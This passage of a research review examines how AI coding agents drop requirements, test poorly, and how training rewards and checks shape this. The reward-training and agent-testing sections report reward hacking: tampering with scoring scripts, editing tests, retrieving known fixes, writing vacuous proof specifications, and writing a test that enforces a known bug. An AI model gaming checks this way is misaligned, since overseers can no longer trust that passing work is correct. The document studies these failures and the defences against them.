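Researchers can also look for a constraint in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied everyday questions with an unstated requirement. One question is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models answer "walk", although the car has to be there. Each of the 100 scenarios had a second version in which the requirement did not apply.

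The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to tell the two versions apart. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Yet the strength of this signal correlated only weakly with how strongly the model preferred the right answer (0.13 for Qwen and 0.22 for GPT-OSS, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

Li and colleagues then tested whether the signal could change the answer. They ran each model on a version of the question that spelled out the requirement, copied some of the resulting activations, and inserted them while the model processed the original question. For Qwen, this typically multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 590 (e^6.38). For GPT-OSS, it had almost no effect. They conclude that the models encode the requirement but don't use it when deciding. The intervention supports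 this for Qwen, but the evidence for GPT-OSS comes mainly from the probe.

A probe can overstate what a model knows, as Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) found in *Decodable but Not Actionable*. They gave models text descriptions of engineering sketches and trained probes to tell whether each sketch had too few constraints, too many, or the right number. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.72 to 0.74 with trained models and 0.68 to 0.69 with copies whose weights were random. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so most of what the probes used must have been in the input text. The probes in the car wash study could also have picked up differences in wording between the two versions.

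Making a requirement more prominent can also do harm. Li and colleagues tried four prompts on ten models, including one that asked for a list of preconditions before the answer. The prompts raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points on average when the hidden requirement applied, but lowered it by 38 to 46 points when it didn't, because the models brought up the requirement anyway and answered as if it mattered. The questions weren't about software, but the result suggests that a model can fail by giving a constraint too much influence as well as too little.

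### Considering the right choice and rejecting it

Agents sometimes write down why they are departing from a requirement. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, define this behaviour by three conditions:

1. The agent considers a choice that meets the requirement as the task description states it.
2. It commits to another choice that it has considered, which does not meet the requirement.
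3. It accepts the second choice because that choice meets the requirement under the agent's own assumptions.

At least one of these assumptions doesn't follow from the task description, and Wang and Zhang call such assumptions the agent's "reason". The definition excludes an agent that never thought of the right choice. It also excludes one that knowingly submits wrong work, because that agent doesn't accept the choice. The word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for taking an option that seems good enough.

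Their main example comes from cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into objects whose fields have fixed types. The agent, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, had to add a feature that handles partly convertible input by keeping the fields that convert and recording the ones that fail. A method called `refine` should then take new data and return a new result, "fixing failed fields with new data while preserving structured fields", meaning the fields that have already converted.

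Suppose field a has converted to 1, while b and c have failed. The user calls `refine` with new data that sets a to 5 and b to 2:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before `refine` | 1 | failed | failed |
| What the task requires | 1 | 2 | failed |
| What the agent's code could return | 5 | 2 | failed |

The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which is correct. It then noticed that c would lose its original error message, because the new data doesn't include c. The task didn't require keeping the message, but to keep it, the agent decided to merge the new data with the whole original input, which can overwrite a. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable" and adopted a looser reading of the requirement. The finished code failed 2 of the 69 tests, so the whole task counted as failed. In another run, the agent reconsidered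 the decision and met both aims with code that kept the error message, left a unchanged and passed every test.

### Four kinds of reason

To collect more cases, Wang and Zhang asked agents to report every place where they had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently from what the task states. They did this for all 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, with two models. They found four kinds of reason:

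| Reason | What the agent tells itself | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement can mean something else, which the code does meet | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | Some of the situations it covers won't arise | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | It clashes with another requirement, so it can give way | 13 | 23 |
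| Total | | 90 | 227 |

The reports came from 61 of the 113 tasks for GPT-5.6 Luna and 105 for DeepSeek.

The counts don't measure how often satisficing makes agents fail. Two coding agents labelled the reports, and a researcher checked only the labels they disagreed on. The labels also include cases where the agent was still undecided, and they describe what the agent reported, not what its final code did. Asking agents to list departures may also have prompted them to think of new ones. When GPT-5.6 Luna worked without this request, it passed 47% of its attempts at tasks where it had reported a departure that it later reconsidered, so many of these departures either didn't happen or did no harm.

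### What changes the agent's mind

An agent that has accepted a choice has no reason to call it a mistake, so asking it to look for mistakes may not help. Wang and Zhang designed SATISFIX to avoid this problem. Just before the agent writes code, it receives a message that appears to come from the project's maintainers. The message says they may revise the task description and asks which parts would need to change. This makes the agent an advisor whose job includes reporting where it departs from the description.

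The next message states that the first one did not come from the maintainers and that the task has not changed. The agent must reconsider every choice it reported, list the alternatives, and plan how to check each one against the original description. A last message tells it to carry out the plan, settle each choice, and finish the task.

On DeepSWE, averaged over four runs, SATISFIX raised GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate from 44.3% to 50.2%, DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 53.3% to 57.1%, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 42.3% to 47.8%. Three existing methods in which a model checks its own work raised Luna's rate by at most 2 percentage points.

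As the hypothesis predicts, SATISFIX helped Luna mainly on tasks with a reported departure. Luna passed 55.7% of these 61 tasks with SATISFIX and 47.1% without it. On the other 52 tasks, the rates were nearly the same, at 42.3% and 40.9%. DeepSeek's results were less regular. It did worse with SATISFIX than without it on the 36 tasks where it had to reconsider three or more departures, perhaps because its plan already depended on too many of them.

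Wang and Zhang then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Here are the results for Luna, with one run for each version:

| What the agent received before writing code | Tasks passed (of 113) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 | 43.4% |
| The task description again, and a request to check its plan for mistakes | 50 | 44.2% |
| A direct question about departures, then the recheck, without the advisor role | 49 | 43.4% |
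| The advisor role, without the recheck | 54 | 47.8% |
| All of SATISFIX | 56 | 49.6% |

These results are evidence against simple forgetting. If the agent had lost track of the requirements, showing it the description again should have helped, but this led to only one more success. The advisor role made a larger difference, although it gave the agent no new information about the task. The agent apparently knew the requirement but interpreted it in a way that allowed the wrong choice.

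However, the comparison depends on few tasks. Luna's pass rate varied by about 3 percentage points (one standard deviation) when Wang and Zhang reran the same version. The difference between two single runs would typically vary by about 4 points, so chance could account for much of the 6.2-point drop from removing the advisor role. The overall gain from SATISFIX is more reliable because it comes from four runs of each version. SATISFIX is also applied before the agent writes any code, so the results don't rule out that agents forget requirements later in a long task.

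SATISFIX prevented only about 11% of Luna's failures on DeepSWE. Agents may satisfice more often than that, since the method intervenes once per task and doesn't address later choices. But many of the remaining failures could have other causes, such as inability or requirements that the agent never noticed.

### Settling too early

Satisficing does the most damage when the agent builds on a wrong choice before questioning it. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) call it "premature commitment" when an agent settles on one interpretation so early that it misses useful chances to revise it. The result can look coherent because every later step is consistent with the first interpretation.

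To detect when an agent settles, Mehta and Datta had Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 questions with a search tool, ten times each. At the fourth step, they compared the model's activations across the ten runs. When the activations were more alike, the runs varied less in length, with a correlation of −0.35. Most of this correlation disappeared once they controlled for the text the runs had retrieved. Runs that had read the same documents had similar activations and behaved similarly.

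The measure also doesn't show whether the agent settled on the right answer. Activations were about as similar for questions the model consistently got wrong as for those it usually got right. When a prompt told the agent to commit to a strategy, its runs varied 28% less than with neutral text of the same length, but they were no more accurate. Mehta and Datta therefore treat the measure as a sign that an agent has settled, whether or not it did so too soon.

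They didn't test coding agents. In the cattrs run, the agent's written reasoning shows that it adopted the looser reading of "preserving" before writing any code. The faulty method followed from that decision.

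## Does training favour the part of a task that can be checked?

An agent may settle for the checked part of a task because its training rewarded only that part. AI companies train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program such as a test suite scores the model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Meeting a requirement that no test covers does not directly raise the score.

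### How the tests shape the model

Training on a single task usually has four steps:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at the task, often eight.
2. A program runs the tests on each attempt and turns the results into a reward, such as 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is called the attempt's advantage.
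4. The software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one.

Suppose a user asks for a function that exports orders to a file and adds that customers' addresses must not appear in the log. The tests check only the file. In a group of two attempts, A ignores the log and B removes the addresses from it:

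| What happens | Reward for A | Reward for B | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass the tests | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B's change to the log breaks a test | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| B passes but loses half its reward for taking longer | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| B's extra care also exposes a bug that A misses | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

If both attempts pass, training doesn't teach the model to follow the instruction about the log. If B's extra work breaks a test or takes too many steps, training favours ignoring the instruction. With two attempts, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward into +1 and −1, so B is penalised as much for being slow as for failing. But training can favour following the instruction if careful attempts pass more tests on average.

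Training methods differ in whether they penalise long attempts. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to write tests and halved the reward of any attempt that took at least nine turns more than the shortest one with the same result. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) instead excluded attempts that hit a length limit from training.

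The basic method can also reinforce useless work. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) explains that it gives every part of an attempt the same advantage. If an agent writes a correct decoder and a random-bytes fuzzer, and the decoder passes the hidden tests, training makes both more likely.

The tests may also check for the wrong thing. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined tasks from SWE-Gym, a public training collection, and found that 55% had a test that rejects correct fixes. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two other benchmarks than models trained on the original ones.

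### Four kinds of reward

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team argues that any automatic check can only approximate what a user wants, and that training widens the gap because the model learns to exploit it. The team tried four kinds of reward:

| Source of the reward | What it can miss | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, for changes to existing projects | Requirements without tests, and how the agent got its answer | Passes without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5% after the team added monitoring |
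| A judge that operates a web page in a browser | How smooth and comfortable the page feels to use | The score in a test rated by people rose from 78 to 84 |
| Users' replies during real work | Most replies contain no clear verdict | The score on an internal benchmark was 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for ordinary training on the same conversations |
| An agent that inspects a whole new project | Faults that appear only when the program runs | Training on projects it approved led to a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random selection of the same size |

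The results come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which reward is best. The team used tests and the browser judge in reinforcement learning, but used the replies and the inspecting agent to weight or select training examples.

The browser judge replaced judges that looked only at source code and screenshots. Models trained with those earlier judges learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. With the browser judge, code length stayed stable and the pages scored better on test tasks.

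Users' replies come closest to showing what users want, but they seldom contain praise. A language model labelled 76.6% of replies after the opening request as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. Satisfied users mostly moved on to their next request, but a neutral reply could also come from a user who hasn't yet noticed a problem.

The inspecting agent often did its own job superficially. It judged projects by reading the code without running anything, or wrote tests too simple to find real bugs. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, or made excuses for failing tests. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four projects 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%.

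### Shortcuts learned during training

The Qwen Team's clearest evidence that training can favour the check over the task comes from its work with tests. It trained a model with and without a monitor that read each attempt's commands and edits. When the monitor found a shortcut, such as looking up the original fix online, the training software reduced the reward. These are the averages over three benchmarks:

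| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, with a shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor had the higher total but did much less legitimate work. During its training, the pass rate stayed high while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts. The two runs differed in whether they used the monitor, so the comparison is causal evidence that the reward changed how the model worked. The size of the effect is less certain, because the same monitor set the penalties and counted the shortcuts, so any shortcut it missed would be counted as legitimate work.

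The reward favours only some kinds of cheating. In an earlier analysis of another version of the model, 60.0% of all attempts passed. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time, so training would tend to reinforce retrieval. Attempts that tampered with the scoring scripts passed only 41.5% of the time, perhaps because agents resorted to tampering on harder tasks or because the team had already secured the scripts.

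*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports similar behaviour. Before defences were added, agents edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% and read the project's history, which can contain the fix, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%.

These are cases of reward hacking, and a monitor can find them because they leave suspicious commands in the record. An agent that never tests a requirement leaves no such evidence.

### Have laboratories trained agents to test well?

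Luu suspects that AI companies haven't trained agents to test software well. Agents have become good at making programs run faster within a limited task, which doesn't surprise Luu because companies can easily create many such tasks for training. Testing looks to Luu like the same sort of problem, so agents' poor results at it are puzzling. Luu suggests that companies may not have tried because too few people know how to test effectively, or that testing is harder to turn into training tasks than it looks.

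When Luu asked ChatGPT to check this claim, its response linked to three papers as evidence that researchers had already trained agents to test. Luu replied that the researchers had trained models to write unit tests the way most programmers do, which would produce exactly the poor testing seen in the experiment. Luu argues that people in several fields where correctness matters have independently adopted methods nearly opposite to writing small unit tests. Luu knows of some training research on randomised testing but doubts that the big companies have seriously used it, because their models test so badly without guidance.

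Reinforcement learning could probably build on behaviour that Luu's agents already showed. Five of the 160 fuzzing runs generated well-formed inputs and found real bugs. At that rate, about 22% of groups of eight attempts would include at least one such run (1 − (155/160)⁸). For Kani, which caught a non-trivial bug in one run out of 160, the figure would be about 5%. A reward for finding bugs could make successful fuzzing runs more common.

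### Rewarding tests that find faults

Training a model to write better tests requires a reward that useless tests don't receive. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rewarding tests only for passing on correct code encourages trivial ones. Huang and colleagues avoid rewarding coverage for a similar reason.

Several groups have instead rewarded tests that distinguish correct code from incorrect code. Huang and colleagues inserted faults into Python functions and rewarded models for catching them with few tests. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded each new test only if it caught a fault that earlier tests had missed. Tao and colleagues rewarded tests that failed on the original bug, passed on the correct fix, and distinguished good repairs from bad ones.

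*HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the kind of testing Luu wants. The model wrote one piece of code to generate inputs and another to check the program's outputs. It earned a reward of 1 if the tests passed on a correct program and failed on a faulty one, and 0.1 if the inputs made the two programs behave differently but the output checks were wrong.

All four groups got large improvements:

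| Study and model size | What the figure measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Inserted faults caught | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, 27 billion | Inserted faults caught | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 8 billion | Inserted faults caught | 29.2% | 74.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, 4 billion | Responses that exposed the bug | 42.1% | 69.9% |
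| Tao and colleagues, 35 billion | Tests that failed on the bug and passed on the fix | 22.2% | 62.2% |

The studies used different tasks, so their figures aren't comparable. Liu and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to imitate a larger model's tests. Part of the improvement that Tao and colleagues report came from a similar imitation stage rather than from reinforcement learning.

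The design of the reward made a large difference. When Huang and colleagues gave a whole set of tests one reward, based mainly on the faults it caught, the small model improved only from 14.5% to 18.9%. Their full method also credits each test for the faults it is the first to catch, so the model can learn which of its tests were useful. If three tests catch 40, 2 and 0 new faults out of 100, the average is 14, so the first test gets a bonus based on +26 and the others get penalties based on −12 and −14.

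Liu and colleagues' results suggest that models need practice with this style of testing. On the same benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters exposed the bug in 55.1% of responses when it wrote generators and checkers, and 54.8% when it wrote pairs of inputs and expected outputs. After training, a model an eighth the size reached 69.9%. However, the trained model fell back on fixed expected outputs more often on harder problems.

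Better tests also led to better repairs. Tao and colleagues gave the tests to a second agent, which fixed bugs. Without tests from the first agent, the repair agent resolved 61.2% of issues. Tests from the first agent before training lowered this to 57.3%, because wrong tests misled the repair agent. After both agents were trained, they resolved 72.6% together, compared with 68.3% for the trained repair agent alone.

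These studies show that reinforcement learning can teach models to write more useful tests, as Luu suspected, but not that it would fix the Zstandard fuzzers. Most of the tasks were short functions or programming problems, and training required a known correct program or fix. On larger projects, Huang and colleagues' model caught only 23.1% of inserted faults, up from 16.6%.

### Training against a fixed specification

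A model rewarded for passing a proof verifier can earn the reward without proving anything useful about its code if it also writes the specification. Some of Yan and colleagues' models did this with trivially true postconditions such as `500 <= 5000`. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the model from writing its own specification by giving it one and rejecting any change to it.

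They also gave credit for partial proofs. Before each task, they counted the conditions the program had to satisfy, so the model couldn't raise its score by setting itself easy ones. Postconditions as a group have twice the weight of safety conditions, such as staying within an array. If there are four postconditions and two safety conditions, a program that proves three postconditions and both safety conditions gets (1 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5 ≈ 0.83, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would give it 0.

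Bonuses and penalties then make honest work worth more than cheating:

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| An honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| A proof that passes only because the model changed the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

Training with partial credit raised the share of verified programs from 66.1% to 93.5% on Dafny tasks that required both code and proof. The same model trained with a pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%. The two runs had the same settings apart from the reward, so the comparison is good causal evidence that partial credit helped. Training the model to imitate finished proofs lowered the share to 53.2%.

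The benefit was less clear when the agent had to fix a real project and also submit a separate verified program describing the required behaviour. The project's hidden tests graded the repair because the proof didn't cover the project's own code. When a second model helped with the proofs, the share of issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Without this helper, it went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear upward trend during training.

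Fixing the specification in advance stops the model from weakening it, but someone still has to include the deciding constraint.

### Does training explain what deployed agents do?

The controlled comparisons show that changing the reward changes what a model does, even when the model and tasks stay the same. None of them traces a failure in a deployed agent to its training. Luu's experiment, for example, used a finished model, and outsiders don't know which rewards OpenAI used to train it.

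Studies of already trained agents can't show whether training causes them to favour what can be checked. In *FeatureArc*, work that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, hardly more than the 50.4% for all work. This fits the idea that training never rewarded agents for writing tests that distinguish correct code from incorrect code, but it also fits Kreinin's simpler explanation that models test badly because most software is badly tested. Ma and colleagues' experiment, in which agents put a table's features in the demo instead of the library, doesn't settle the question either, because they varied the agents' access to tests, not their training.

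The training explanation predicts that agents should do best where results are quick to measure. Their skill at making programs faster fits this, but an agent can also time its code while it works, so quick measurement helps it during the task as well as in training. Test quality is also quick to measure. Huang and colleagues needed about a second to score each set of tests, and Liu and colleagues needed 0.06 seconds. Slow measurement therefore can't explain why agents test badly. The training explanation also depends on Luu's assumption that companies haven't rewarded good testing, which nobody outside those companies can check.

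Training on hidden tests can also make agents more thorough. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which sells training data, trained the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Each stated requirement had at least one hidden check, and the reward was the share of checks passed. In tasks based on existing projects, breaking any existing feature reduced the reward to zero. The model's score rose on all six outside benchmarks. On DeepSWE, it rose from 31.0% to 43.4%, and the model needed fewer steps.

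Mehta and colleagues then compared attempts from before and after training. The original model tended to drop requirements and test only the cases its code already handled. The trained model implemented the whole request and based its tests on the requirements, although the reward never measured test quality. The selection argument predicts this result when nearly every requirement has a check, because careful work then earns more reward.

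The higher scores are good evidence that the training worked, but the account of the model's habits is weaker. Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts only from tasks that the model had newly learned to solve, where its work was bound to look better. They also didn't train a comparison model with a simpler reward, so the improvement could have come from the tasks rather than the reward.

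## Which instructions and checks keep agents to the purpose?

Most users can't change a model's training, but they can change its instructions and the checks its work must pass. An instruction can name a technique, explain how to use it, or state what it must find, such as an input on which a correct and an incorrect decoder give different results. Luu's experiment included all three kinds, because agents in four further conditions could open a testing skill.

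### Four testing skills

Luu asked Codex to find relevant skills, used its top three results, and wrote a fourth in about two minutes. Each skill was available in 160 runs:

| Skill | Contents | Runs that opened it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegel | The library's official guide, over 20,000 tokens with its Rust reference | 157 | Slightly less correct than Hegel alone; cost 26% more at medium effort and 41% more at xhigh |
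| Trail of Bits | A guide to property-based testing | 108 | Simple, unhelpful property tests |
| ECC | A Rust testing guide that prescribes TDD | 153 | Nearly as correct as the plain request |
| Luu's own | Five short instructions | Not reported | The highest score of all conditions |

Agents reread the Hegel skill throughout the task, which added 16% to 18% to the cost. Most of the remaining increase came from extra work the skill prescribed. Agents wrote more tests, but these mostly checked that malformed input didn't cause a crash or that simple data survived a round trip. The tests missed the error-prone parts of the format.

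The Trail of Bits skill recommended Proptest but required approval before adding a library. The agents had nobody to give approval, so they didn't add it.

ECC's score is misleading because it includes 16 runs that the skill did not influence. Seven agents never opened the skill and nine opened it late, and all 16 wrote fully correct decoders. The runs that the skill influenced scored below average. This suggests the skill did harm, but agents chose when to open it, so those runs may also have differed in other ways.

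Luu's own skill asked agents to do five things:

1. Before writing code, list the areas likely to contain subtle bugs and the likely mistakes in each. Then find a check on which a mistake would change the result, preferably with asymmetric inputs or values on both sides of a boundary.
2. Afterwards, work out the right results for risky areas again in a fresh context, without using the finished code.
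3. Use generated inputs where practical, and spend little effort on checking only for crashes.
4. Aim those inputs at interesting parts of the code, which may require structured inputs.
5. Settle uncertain details by independent reasoning, also in a fresh context.

With this skill, more agents wrote meaningful tests, but they almost never used a fresh context. They also wrote their input generators by hand, although Proptest was available. The palindrome test came from one of these runs, even though the first instruction asked for asymmetric inputs.

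The top score is weak evidence that the skill works, because chance could explain much of the difference between conditions.

Luu thinks the other skills read like tutorials for people, whereas a model already has some knowledge of testing and needs statements that change its usual behavior. But that behavior varies between models, and Luu found that several prompts that worked reliably with GPT-5.5 worked less well or not at all with GPT-5.6. A short corrective skill may therefore need rewriting for each release.

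Pasternak and colleagues also tried instructions aimed at known mistakes. After studying how Codex's tests went wrong, they told it to list all the source files first, to make sure inputs reached the intended code, to derive expected results independently, and to measure coverage before stopping. Here are the results on 41 projects:

| | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code executed | 92.2% | 96.4% |
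| Inserted faults caught | 70.0% | 73.6% |
| Vacuous tests | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Overlap between tests | 18.0% | 20.8% |

The new tests missed about an eighth fewer faults. The standard prompt already asked for assertions that would fail if the behaviour changed, so the improvement probably came from the added steps, perhaps mainly from measuring coverage. Pasternak and colleagues ran the new prompt only once per project, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

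### Do agents follow a project's standing instructions?

Many projects keep instructions for agents in a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Unlike a skill, which the agent may never open, the harness loads this file at the start of every session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied 621 versions of such files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made in 268 public projects. They measured compliance in three steps:

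1. A language model picked out instructions that were explicit, described a concrete action, and left evidence in the project's files. Of 14,902 candidates, 6,552 qualified.
2. Another model wrote ten checking scripts for each instruction, along with ten pairs of example commits, in which one commit obeyed the instruction and the other broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it handled at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. This produced scripts for 4,123 instructions.
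3. The researchers ran each script on commits that changed a relevant type of file. They found such commits for 2,053 instructions.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits. They followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3%. Many instructions had only one to three relevant commits, which makes all-or-nothing results more likely. Even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were always or never followed.

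Agents followed instructions about testing less often (49.2%) than instructions about the details of the code (63.6%). This difference remained when the researchers excluded instructions with few relevant commits. Among the larger categories, agents least often followed instructions about the development process, such as how to format commit messages (34.0%). There were only 50 of these instructions, and their difference from other categories was no longer statistically significant after the same exclusion.

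A researcher checked 94 of the scripts by hand and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly tested their instruction. The most common fault was to treat an example in the instruction as a literal requirement. Such a script could reject every commit, so agents probably did follow some of the instructions counted as "never followed". Other scripts reported compliance when they found no evidence either way, which raises the average. The study also can't show how often agents would have done the same thing without the instruction.

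Instructions such as "run the linter" (a tool that flags suspicious code) were excluded because running it leaves no evidence in the files. Having the build run such a step is a safer way to make sure it happens every time.

Context files also tend to name a check without explaining what it should find. Voria and colleagues cite a study by Ardic and colleagues in which 249 of 300 projects listed test commands, but far fewer gave guidance on test strategy. They also cite Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that agents used tools named in a context file much more often than other tools. Yet files written by developers raised task success only slightly, and context files increased costs by about 20%. Luu similarly found that all the agents told to use QuickCheck did so but gained little from it.

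### A build that fails when inserted faults survive

A mutation gate is a required build step that runs a mutation testing tool, which inserts faults into the code to check whether the tests catch them. If the tests miss too many, the build fails and the agent receives a list of the missed faults.

Such a gate would reject many test suites that look fine. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, had agents write tests for 165 command-line programs from detailed specifications, without seeing the code. They then ran the tests on an average of 74 faulty versions of each program, each of which broke one requirement:

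| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that passed on the correct program | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Faulty versions caught | 55.5% | 37.7% |

One specification required a search command to accept several files. Sol's tests used only one file, so they missed a version that ignored the second file. Opus tried inserting faults to check its own tests in 33 of the 165 tasks, and Sol in none, so a gate that requires this check would add a step that agents usually skip.

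The agent can also use the list of surviving faults to choose its next step. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) separates faults in code that no test runs from faults that the tests ran but didn't detect. The first kind needs a test that reaches the code, and the second needs a stronger assertion. In *Test vs Mutant* (2026), one agent writes tests while another inserts new faults where the tests are weak.

The Zstandard formula shows how a gate can help and how an agent can still get around it. Suppose the agent has written `|` instead of `+`, and its only test sets byte1 to 5 and byte2 to 0. If the tool replaces `|` with `+`, it produces the correct formula, but the test gets 32,517 from both versions. The tool counts the change as a surviving fault, so the agent has to add a test on which the two versions differ, for example with byte2 set to 1. If the agent works out the expected result from the format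 description, it gets 32,773 and discovers its mistake. If it copies the result from its own code, it gets 32,517, and the gate passes with the bug still there.

A gate therefore catches weak assertions and vacuous tests, but not a mistake that the code and tests share. It can also miss a forgotten feature, because there is no code for the tool to break. Vacuity checks do a similar job for proofs, with a similar limit.

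The main drawback is the time this takes. Pasternak and colleagues inserted up to 120 faults per project. In their largest projects, the human-written tests took 17.5 seconds on average, so running them once for each of 120 faults would take about 35 minutes, plus the time to compile each version.

Unrealistic faults can also make the gate a poor measure of test quality. When Egashira and colleagues didn't tell the model to change a program's underlying logic, it sometimes produced faults that appeared only with the exact values used in an existing test. One fault depended on two particular port numbers, so a good test with different numbers would have missed it.

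These studies measure the quality of agents' tests. Whether a mutation gate also makes their finished programs more correct appears to be untested.

### Acceptance tests that the agent can't read

An acceptance test checks whether a finished product is good enough to deliver. If someone other than the coding agent writes the test, it can catch a requirement that the agent left out of both its code and its own tests. *CodeMeepo* (2026), a system for translating software into another language, uses a set of these tests, fixed before work starts. A separate agent that writes no code runs them and reports how many passed and what seems to be missing. The agents that change the code never see the tests themselves.

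Outside verification can help even when it reveals very little. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, telling agents only that verification had failed raised the completion rate from 51% to 59%. But somebody has to write and maintain the tests, and withholding them deprives the agent of useful information. In a separate experiment, *BOBA* found that showing agents the tests for earlier requests raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 percentage points for both models with usable results. Those tests protected existing features and revealed names and conventions that the next request relied on. A project could therefore show agents the tests for finished features and withhold only those for new work.

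Hiding the tests' source code doesn't stop an agent from working towards passing them. In a study by Ma and colleagues, some agents that could run the tests but not read them still put the table's features in the demo instead of the library. The tests passed wherever the features were, so the researchers needed no-op ablation to confirm this.

One way to limit this is to reveal less about the tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that improves agents automatically and sets some test cases aside at the start. After each round, it releases only the pass rate on these cases. In its largest trial, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 on the 19 withheld ones. The paper treats this as evidence that the improvement was general, but the 10.5-point gain comes from only two cases. With four to eight withheld cases, a single case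 changes the rate by 12 to 25 points.

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) reports separate pass rates for visible and hidden tests. If only the visible rate rises, the agent may be fitting its work to the tests it can see. The hidden rate becomes less informative if people keep describing hidden test failures to the agent.

### Test code in a separate package

Jamie Brandon told Luu that agents on one project wrote reasonable end-to-end tests, which run the whole program, with stand-ins for its input and output. This worked only after Brandon moved the tests into a separate Rust package. Brandon also added instructions to AGENTS.md to keep tests in that package and leave the program's public interface unchanged.

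A Rust package can't call another package's private functions, so the compiler enforces part of this separation. The agent has to test the program through the interface that other code uses. If it follows the instructions, it also won't expose internal code to make testing easier. These limits can prevent tests that depend on internal details or check only a small helper function.

The separation makes some useful tests harder to write. A unit test inside the decoder can pass two bytes directly to the sequence formula, but a test through the public interface needs a valid file containing a block with at least 32,768 sequences, so a project may need both kinds. The arrangement can also become a proxy for good testing, because a tidy package can still be full of trivial tests. The evidence is the experience of one programmer, Brandon, who changed the location of the tests and the instructions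 at the same time, so their effects can't be separated.

Strict boundaries can also encourage bad tests if an agent has no way to report a bug. In one of the runs that Pasternak and colleagues studied, Codex noticed that a geometry library calculated a circle's area as 2πr² instead of πr². It then wrote a test that required an area of 8π for a circle with radius 2, instead of the correct 4π. The prompt prohibited changes to the code and told the agent to stop when every test passed, so a correct test would have prevented it from finishing. Letting the agent submit a failing test with an explanation would remove this conflict.

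### Repeating the goal during a long task

A check at the end of a task can detect that an agent has strayed from its purpose only after the agent has done most of the work. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues for a supervisor that intervenes earlier, because an agent may not follow a written plan.

In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a limited form of supervision in which a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, kept notes on the task's requirements, facts about the system and failed attempts. After each step by the working agent, the second model decided whether to add a short reminder to the agent's next input. For example, it warned an agent that the search pattern the agent was writing broke one of the task's conditions.

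Reminders raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on 85 command-line tasks from 37.6% to 45.9%, a gain of seven tasks. Opus 4.6 went from 43.5% to 45.9%, a gain of two tasks that could easily be chance.

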